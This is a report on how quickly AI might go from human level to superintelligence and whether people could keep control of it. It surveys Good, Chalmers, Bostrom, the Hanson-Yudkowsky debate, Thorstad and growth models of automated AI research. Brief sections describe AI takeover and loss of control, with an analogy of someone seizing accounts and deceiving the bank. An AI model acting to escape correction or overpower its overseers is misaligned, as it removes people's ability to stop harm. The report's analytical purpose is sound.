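# The speed of takeoff to superintelligence and the difficulty of controlling it

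## What takeoff and control mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines could set off runaway improvement. Researchers have disagreed since then about how long a takeoff would last, and they disagree as much about whether people could control the result. The two disputes are connected because a short takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes.

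### Superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" owes its present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier short essay of the same title (Bostrom 2009) used a slightly stricter definition, which required a large lead over the best human brains in every significant domain. In the essay, he also argues that such a system is possible because physics does not fix brain power at the human level and machines have some advantages over brains. An artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and each new copy of a machine mind starts with everything its predecessors learned, whereas a human child has to learn from the beginning.

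The breadth of the definition is essential. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, pointed out that machines have long outdone people in narrow fields, from arithmetic to chess. A system that proved theorems no living mathematician could prove would be superhuman in mathematics, but it would count as superintelligent only if it also outdid the best people at running a company, negotiating a treaty, designing a drug and most other things that take thought. Wilks added that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. It doesn't specify how large a lead counts as "greatly", or how many fields a system can fail in before "virtually all" stops being true. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is superintelligent, and this explains some disagreements about when superintelligence will arrive.

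### Takeoff speed

The speed of a takeoff is the length of time between two levels of AI ability, so an estimate means little unless it specifies both. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within a year. The takeoff would therefore last up to about four years if measured from the 20 percent mark, but a year or less if measured from the 100 percent mark.

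Bostrom's book measures takeoff from the point when machines reach human-level intelligence, and sorts takeoffs into three classes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In practice, the classes differ in how much people can do while the takeoff is under way. Over decades, parliaments can pass laws, see them fail and pass better ones. Over months, governments and companies have to rely on the institutions they already have. Over minutes or days, only precautions taken beforehand will help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar point about an intelligence explosion in general: people would face its problems on a far shorter timescale than their institutions are suited to, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

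Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. His scheme has no class for a takeoff of three weeks, although his 2009 essay had imagined radical superintelligence arriving within "weeks, hours".

A larger difficulty is that nobody has settled what would count as the start or end of a takeoff. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that an economist could apply with ordinary statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even a "slow" takeoff would involve very fast growth. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, but to double in four years, the whole world's output would have to grow by about 19 percent a year.

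Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense. He argued that it is usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and that a worse version of very powerful AI would already have a large effect on the world. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in history. The best opposing argument he could find was based on the step from chimpanzees to humans. If a slightly weaker AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and AI would barely affect the economy until the stronger one arrived. He thought the analogy was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas engineers will shape their weaker systems to be useful. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the world will already be in upheaval before the most powerful systems appear, as Christiano expected, or will still look fairly normal.

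Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for times when the economy doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The second case rests on very sparse records, and figures for prehistoric output are partly guesswork. If they are roughly right, even the Industrial Revolution was "slow" by this standard, and a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

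A slow takeoff could still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why with a simple model. In the model, AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table applies this model to invented amounts and assumes human output grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
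|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 1.2 | 93.6 | |
| 1 | 94.2 | 3.7 | 97.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 96.1 | 11.1 | 107.2 | 9% |
| 3 | 98.0 | 33.3 | 131.4 | 23% |
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | 52% |
| 5 | 102.0 | 300.0 | 402.0 | 101% |

The total more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and it doubles within a single year only after that, so this is a slow takeoff on Christiano's test. Someone living through it would see a good year, then a boom, and by year 5 an economy more than four times its original size. AI output tripling each year is roughly the dividing line between slow and fast. If it grew tenfold each year instead, the takeoff would count as fast. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people did, and the total would have risen by only about a fifth over the previous four years.

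As some researchers have argued, the test has a serious weakness for questions of control, because economic output may be a late sign of takeoff. A system could get beyond anyone's power to correct it before it had added much to the world's income, so growth figures would look ordinary while people could still affect the outcome.

"Fast" is also a different claim from "discontinuous", because speed is about total time and discontinuity is about the size of a single step. Suppose a laboratory's best system does the work of one average researcher in January 2040. In March the engineers change the training method, and overnight the system does the work of two. It then doesn't improve until January 2050, when a new method starts to yield gains of one percent a day. After a year of these gains, the system does the work of about 76 researchers. The step in March 2040 was discontinuous, but it came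 in a slow decade. Progress in 2050 was very fast, though no step was larger than one percent. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but which nobody should want to ski down. Continuous progress does let people see weaker systems before stronger ones, though it may not give them long to study the weaker ones.

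### Recursive self-improvement

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. In the pure form Bostrom describes, a "seed AI" that is advanced enough and easy enough to modify designs a smarter version of itself. That version does the same, and each cycle takes less time than the last. The result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances happen in months or less.

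A mild form of this feedback loop is old and harmless. Suppose a coding assistant makes programmers 10 percent quicker at a task that takes up 5 percent of their week. They save half a percent of their time, and the next version of the assistant arrives perhaps half a percent sooner. The loop is weak because people still do nearly all the work. It becomes strong near what Bostrom's book calls the crossover, the point past which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

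Even past that point, an explosion is not guaranteed. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into making the system smarter divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. After the crossover, the effort grows as the system improves. The difficulty may grow too, since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. If it grows faster than the effort, each cycle takes longer than the one before and improvement eventually stalls. Claims about the speed of recursive self-improvement therefore need their own evidence.

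### Alignment, oversight and loss of control

People use "control" loosely for several things that can come apart.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. A babysitter asked to have a child asleep by eight could do it by giving the child a large spoonful of cough syrup. This would meet the parents' request but not their intention, and a misaligned AI system can fail in the same way.

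Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it and correct it. Seeing is the easiest of the three. A car owner can watch a mechanic do the whole repair and still not know whether the car needed the new part. Everyone overseeing a superintelligent system would be in the owner's position, because the system would by definition be better than they are at nearly all the work they were trying to check.

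Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system that acts against their interests. A man could lose control of his finances in a similar way if he let his nephew manage his bank account, and the nephew changed the passwords, put the house in his own name and persuaded the bank that his uncle was confused. The uncle may fully understand what is happening but have no way to stop it.

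Misalignment alone is not a loss of control, because if oversight works, people notice the fault and fix it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI takeover as the risk of an AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger. An obedient AI would make that danger worse, so success at alignment and oversight does not settle who should give the orders.

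### The systems of late 2026, and a change of name

No system of late 2026 is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. The best ones can finish many tasks, especially in programming, that would take a skilled person hours. Their abilities are uneven, though, and a system that solves a hard technical problem may fail at something a careful clerk would get right. According to measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about themselves, AI systems do a substantial and growing part of the work in AI research, but people still set the priorities and step in when long tasks go wrong. People are therefore still part of the self-improvement loop, and how much they contribute is an empirical question.

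The American government now uses nearly the same term for artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but leaves older regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

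The order defines the new term to mean what "artificial intelligence" already means in American law. It does not claim that anyone has built a superintelligence in the technical sense. As Business Today explains in *'AI is like fake news'*, the legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This would include a program that suggests films.

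MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that Trump had called for the change in a speech to the United Nations a week earlier because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted the next day that the president was taking over an existing technical term. The definition may change, as the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress. The term may also spread beyond government. The Straits Times's *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported Trump's statement that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

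In American official documents from after September 2026, "Super Intelligence" means AI of any kind, including the least capable systems. This report uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, to mean a system that does not yet exist.

How fast could AI go from human level to superintelligence, and could people oversee and correct the resulting system? A third question is what it means that people so often discuss the first two in the language of salvation and apocalypse.

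## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the 2008 debate over it

Most arguments for a fast takeoff derive from a few sentences I. J. Good published in 1965. His argument depends most on how much better each new machine would be than the last.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps.

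1. People will build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people could design.
4. The new machine can do the same in turn, and so can each one after it.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The explosion depends on the fourth step, but the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good never spelled it out.

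The first step is a forecast. Good thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. He guessed better about its design, which he expected to include vast artificial neural circuitry. The second and third steps follow almost directly from the definition of the machine. The fourth is weaker, because "better" could mean better by any amount.

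Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, the successor designs one that is 5 percent more capable than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good requires, but none is more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. If every gain were 10 percent instead, the 49th successor would be over a hundred times as capable as the first machine.

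Good had some reason to expect large gains. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with a baby's at many times the expense. They could then build a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. On this view, most of the expense is in reaching the human level.

In 1965, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers who quote this passage tend to leave out the condition, but *Technological Singularity*, an essay on superhuman intelligence, includes it.

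### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as a set of premises, so that a critic would have to say which one was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops capable systems from using their abilities.

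To support the premise that there will be AI, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, should follow because people can usually improve a method once it works, as they have with almost every computer program. He admitted that this isn't true of every method. For example, people can already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them wouldn't make the children more intelligent.

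The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called it the argument's most crucial assumption and used the series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent to show how it could fail. Without it, machines could keep improving forever and never get far beyond people. When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

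Chalmers's main defence of the thesis compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in ability between them was small on any broad scale, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a little extra ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. But it is little evidence of whether the gains would continue from one generation to the next, because Turing's computers did not go on to design better computers than he could. Chalmers also argued more cautiously that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

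He made two further concessions. First, whether the thesis holds depends on how one measures intelligence, since gains that look proportionate on one scale will shrink on another. Second, an ability that improves itself need not improve other abilities. A system could keep getting better at programming while its skill at making peace between countries stayed the same. Such a system would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it might still be dangerous.

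### The 2008 debate

Good's argument leaves open whether an explosion would happen inside one machine or across a whole economy. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on their shared blog. Their posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" refers to an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

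Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could leap ahead of everyone else by improving itself. Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* describes the most extreme version of this scenario, in which a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement becomes able to take over the world in about a weekend. During the debate, Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent.

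Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop a set of tools useful for improving one another, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail, was years ahead of others and led a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are rarely enough, because most tools also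 need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore expected growth to be spread across many firms, which would trade with one another and copy what worked.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved Engelbart himself. His own evidence came from human evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure, our ancestors' brains kept improving without each step taking exponentially longer than the last. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. The changes in the brain also had disproportionately large effects, since chimpanzees would not develop science even if they were told to test their ideas by experiment.

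He added that until now, the process doing the improving had stayed nearly fixed. Cats don't redesign the evolution that produced them, and scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would remove this limit. Yudkowsky compared earlier progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the speed instead depended on how far the wheelbarrow had already gone, steady progress would turn into exponential growth. He expected the AI's progress to be flat until it was capable enough to do useful work on itself, and explosive after that.

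Hanson answered by pointing to the three great accelerations in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If changing the brain mattered so much more than changing what people know, the first acceleration should have been far larger than the other two. As far as he could tell, all three were of similar size. The winners had also become less dominant over time. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which let others copy the leaders.

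Hanson also thought change could be fast. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he fitted two million years of estimated world output to a series of growth modes, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode could arrive within a century, with the economy doubling in days. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's essay, quotes his later estimate that the transition would last roughly a decade. He thought this was long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems.

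Yudkowsky objected that we can infer little from three past accelerations about a fourth with a different cause. He wanted predictions about AI to rest on an understanding of causes, as when someone predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because they know what it does to nerves and muscles, rather than because it has killed other people. If the next great invention were a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. But he said that predicting the same doubling time for a self-improving superintelligence would mean being badly wrong in at least one of the two cases.

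Hanson answered that his estimate covered whatever invention came next. He also questioned why anyone should trust Yudkowsky's account of causes, since Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concepts himself, while thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades.

Both kinds of evidence are thin. Human evolution is a single case, and it stops at the human level, while the dispute is about what happens beyond that level. The other argument extrapolates from only three accelerations, two of which happened before anyone kept economic records.

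Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. Hanson listed conditions that help the best competitor pull away from the rest, such as winnings that make the next win easier, and conditions that hold it back, such as leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. They still disagreed about whether a leader's feedback loop would widen the gap faster than leaks could close it. Yudkowsky returned to this question in a 2013 technical report that compares local explosions with distributed ones and ends with a section titled "An Open Problem".

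### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's fraction, effort divided by difficulty, makes it possible to quantify the question of returns. He called the quality-adjusted effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance."

Suppose the system now does all the work on itself, so its effort equals its ability, and both start at 1. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the system gains 1 in the first year and reaches 2, then gains 2 in the second year and reaches 4. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with ability, the first year is the same, but in the second year both effort and recalcitrance are 2, so the system gains only 1 and reaches 3.

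| Year | Ability if recalcitrance is constant | Ability if recalcitrance rises with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

If recalcitrance is constant, the system doubles every year, so Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds. If recalcitrance rises, the system keeps improving, but its annual gain falls from 100 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth. Economists who model AI research often combine the numerator and denominator of Bostrom's fraction into a single number, r, for the returns to research effort.

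Bostrom's own example assumed something more favourable than either column, with recalcitrance falling as ability rose. A forum *Summary* of a later critique explains his reasoning. He started from the idea that ability had been doubling every 18 months. If human effort was constant, each unit of ability must have been getting easier to add, because each doubling added twice as much as the last. If the machine's own growing effort then replaced the constant human effort, the doublings would come faster. In his model, ability doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. The infinite result means only that the model stops describing reality before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinite ability.

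### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad granted that machines may approach human intelligence, but denied that anyone had given good reason to expect the growth that is supposed to follow. That growth would have to keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than people, which he considered an extraordinary claim in need of equally strong evidence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he found that many of Bostrom's examples describe what rapid improvement would look like without showing that it will happen.

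Rapid growth often slows down. A model published in 1960 was fitted to world population growth up to that time and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad also expected good ideas to become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first, leaving deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Computer chips have kept improving rapidly, but only because companies spent far more on research. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to maintain that pace rose about eighteenfold.

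This last figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they improved by a factor of about three million over the period, while research effort rose only by a factor of eighteen. Each further unit of progress, measured in transistors, therefore took far less research effort. Thorstad's better objection is that a chip with three million times as many transistors does not make a computer three million times as intelligent. He asked defenders of the explosion to say what they mean by intelligence in claims of that size. Chalmers had seen the same difficulty when he warned that his thesis would hold on some scales and fail on others.

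The best reply to Thorstad is that research effort might grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, so their effort grows slowly, but better AI would itself add research labour. In the chip figures, an eighteenfold rise in research over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took around 14 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling also let a company run twice as many AI chip designers, its research labour would double while the difficulty rose by 14 percent, so doublings would come faster.

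The example leaves out a lot, including the years it takes to build chip factories, the chance that many designers will have the same idea at once, and the slow experiments that some questions need however many people are thinking about them. But it does show that falling research productivity can't by itself rule out an explosion. Thorstad is still right to ask for evidence, because nobody can tell from chips or medicines what the balance will be for AI research, so researchers have to measure it directly.

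### What has happened since 2008

Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw how AI would develop. They argued mainly about hand-coded programs and emulations of human brains, and Hanson guessed that emulations would come first. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the most capable systems came from companies that spent heavily to train large neural networks on huge amounts of data.

Hanson's expectation of many competitors rather than one leader has fared better so far. No small project in a basement has produced a leading system and left the rest of the world behind. Several firms, each with its own large training runs, have made similar progress, and none has held a commanding lead for long. The lead on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, has changed hands repeatedly. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by months rather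 than years. This is roughly what one would expect if useful ideas leak, though rivals could also have found many of the same ideas independently. The index can rank only the systems that Epoch can test, so it could miss a lead that a company kept to itself.

The record doesn't settle what would happen after AI systems took over all of the research. Yudkowsky expected little to happen before the threshold at which a system could usefully redesign itself, and people still set the priorities and step in when long tasks go wrong. A close race among companies that depend on human researchers therefore fits both his view and Hanson's. The race counts against the idea that a small team could cross the threshold by surprise, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen afterward.

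A short lead could also matter more once progress sped up. Suppose a follower reaches each level of ability four months after the leader. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 26 percent more capable than the follower. Once ability doubles every month, the same four-month lead makes the leader sixteen times as capable. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could widen gaps in this way and make it more likely that one developer wins everything. Leaks might still keep the follower only four months behind, but by then four months could be enough for the leader to do something irreversible.

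Superintelligence could still be dangerous if several projects reached it at about the same time. Hanson's growth modes allow for an economy that doubles in days without any one company controlling it, and people could lose control of many systems as well as of one. Yudkowsky has since argued that a superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it.

Much may depend on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new system still needs a training run of several months, the leader has to wait for it, which gives rivals time to copy what they can. If AI researchers learn to make large improvements without a long training run, the leader could go through several generations before a rival finished copying the first.

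## A growth model of AI that does AI research

Economists have long asked whether research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and they have a standard equation for the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies that equation to AI systems that do AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stayed roughly the same. A company can use better software almost at once, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

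### The growth equation

The equation gives the speed at which software improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. Researchers often measure A by how much computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, software quality has tripled.

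Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

This has the same shape as Bostrom's fraction, with effort on top and difficulty underneath. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when labour is added. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, perhaps because many of them try the same idea. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, the growth rate of software quality halves each time that quality doubles.

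While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Progress then stays steady if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom, which happens when software quality doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. In principle, one can estimate r from history by comparing how many times software quality and research labour each doubled over the same period.

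Full automation changes where the labour comes from. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power it takes to run one AI researcher. The same chips can now run twice as many researchers, so A and E have both doubled. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. Other improvements make training more efficient, which gives a company a more capable system instead of more copies of the old one. For these, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable.

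The equation could be wrong in either direction. An endless supply of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably discover nothing important. But a single brilliant researcher may discover something that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case a gain in ability is worth more than the equation implies. Ord calls models of this kind models of a "labour explosion". He treats them as something like a lower limit, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time.

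Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since k^λ never changes, the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, r is above 1, and every improvement in software makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, software keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls, although the software never stops improving. (Ord uses the letter r for 1+λ−β, which has the same threshold but is a different number.)

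### Two runs of the model

In their main example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone now double training efficiency in about that time. After 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. They round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

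The table compares this example with a pessimistic one, in which λ is 0.73 and β is 1.0. The pessimistic figures are this report's own calculations, not the paper's. They use the same equation and first doubling time, but each later doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Months it takes (r = 1.39) | Months since the start | Months it takes (r = 0.73) | Months since the start |
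|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 9.5 | 33.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 13.8 | 59.2 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 96.0 |

Both runs end with software 512 times as good as at the start. The first takes less than a year and a half, and the second takes eight years, by which time progress has slowed to less than a fifth of its original pace.

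An r below 1 rules out continued acceleration, but AI researchers could still get through a great deal of work. A human staff of constant size would need about 190 years to make the same nine doublings without AI, with each taking twice as long as the last. People who expect the second outcome often say that the feedback loop would "fizzle out", which understates how much automation could achieve.

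Even if r is 1.39, the 17-month figure is weak because it depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, the speed also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and β fell to 0.72, r would be unchanged, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

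The second weakness is the starting point. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work, so an expert-level system that needed no more computing power could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. If the equation held for such a sudden jump, with λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. The example avoids this absurd result by starting from today's pace. That choice is cautious, but it also suggests that the equation is unreliable when labour increases that much at once.

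### Where the estimates of r come from

The exponents in the example are averages from Ho and Whitfill (2025). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimated the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended well below it. The pessimistic run above uses a value near the bottom of the 0.73 to 2.09 interval.

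Nobody has a record of how much labour went into AI software, so Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. Paper counts miss work that spills over between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by research in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. Including every computer vision paper would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill also had little data on software quality, only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

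They also estimated r from OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software for language models improved about threefold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method avoids counting papers, but it doesn't account for what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

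All these estimates come from a period when companies were rapidly buying more chips, which may have made r look too high. Suppose software quality doubled three times while research labour doubled twice, giving an r of 1.5. If one of those three doublings was possible only because training runs had become larger, labour produced only two, and the true r was 1. In a software-driven explosion, the supply of chips stays roughly constant, so software progress would lose this contribution from larger training runs.

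This is a real possibility, because some inventions give larger gains at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the Transformer with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. That last figure extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, so it may be far off. If it is even roughly right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from using one or two old discoveries at ever larger scales.

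Other errors would make estimates of r too low. Many estimates assume that software improves about threefold a year, whereas the guess in Epoch AI's post is tenfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold growth from the same labour would roughly double the estimate of r. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length or to use tools.

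The returns to research may therefore be above or below 1. The estimates are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Davidson and his colleague Daniel Eth, who had earlier argued that an explosion was plausible, co-wrote the 2026 paper, and Parker Whitfill also co-wrote the main study of computing power.

### Can labour make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the total supply of computing power stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold, each researcher would have a thousandth as much for experiments. They might make up for it by designing experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting.

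Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case, in which extra labour always helps but can't fully replace the missing chips. In this case, the relevant r is the original r multiplied by labour's share of research input. They estimated this share from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. After some adjustments, they attributed about a third of research input to labour and two-thirds to computing. This cut r to about a third and brought all their estimates below 1.

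The correction greatly changes the 17-month example, which uses the same study's figures without it. Chan and colleagues say that the example assumes no other bottlenecks, and they discuss chips separately. If λ is only a third of 1.40, each doubling takes nearly one and a half times as long as the last, so progress slows more sharply than in the pessimistic run.

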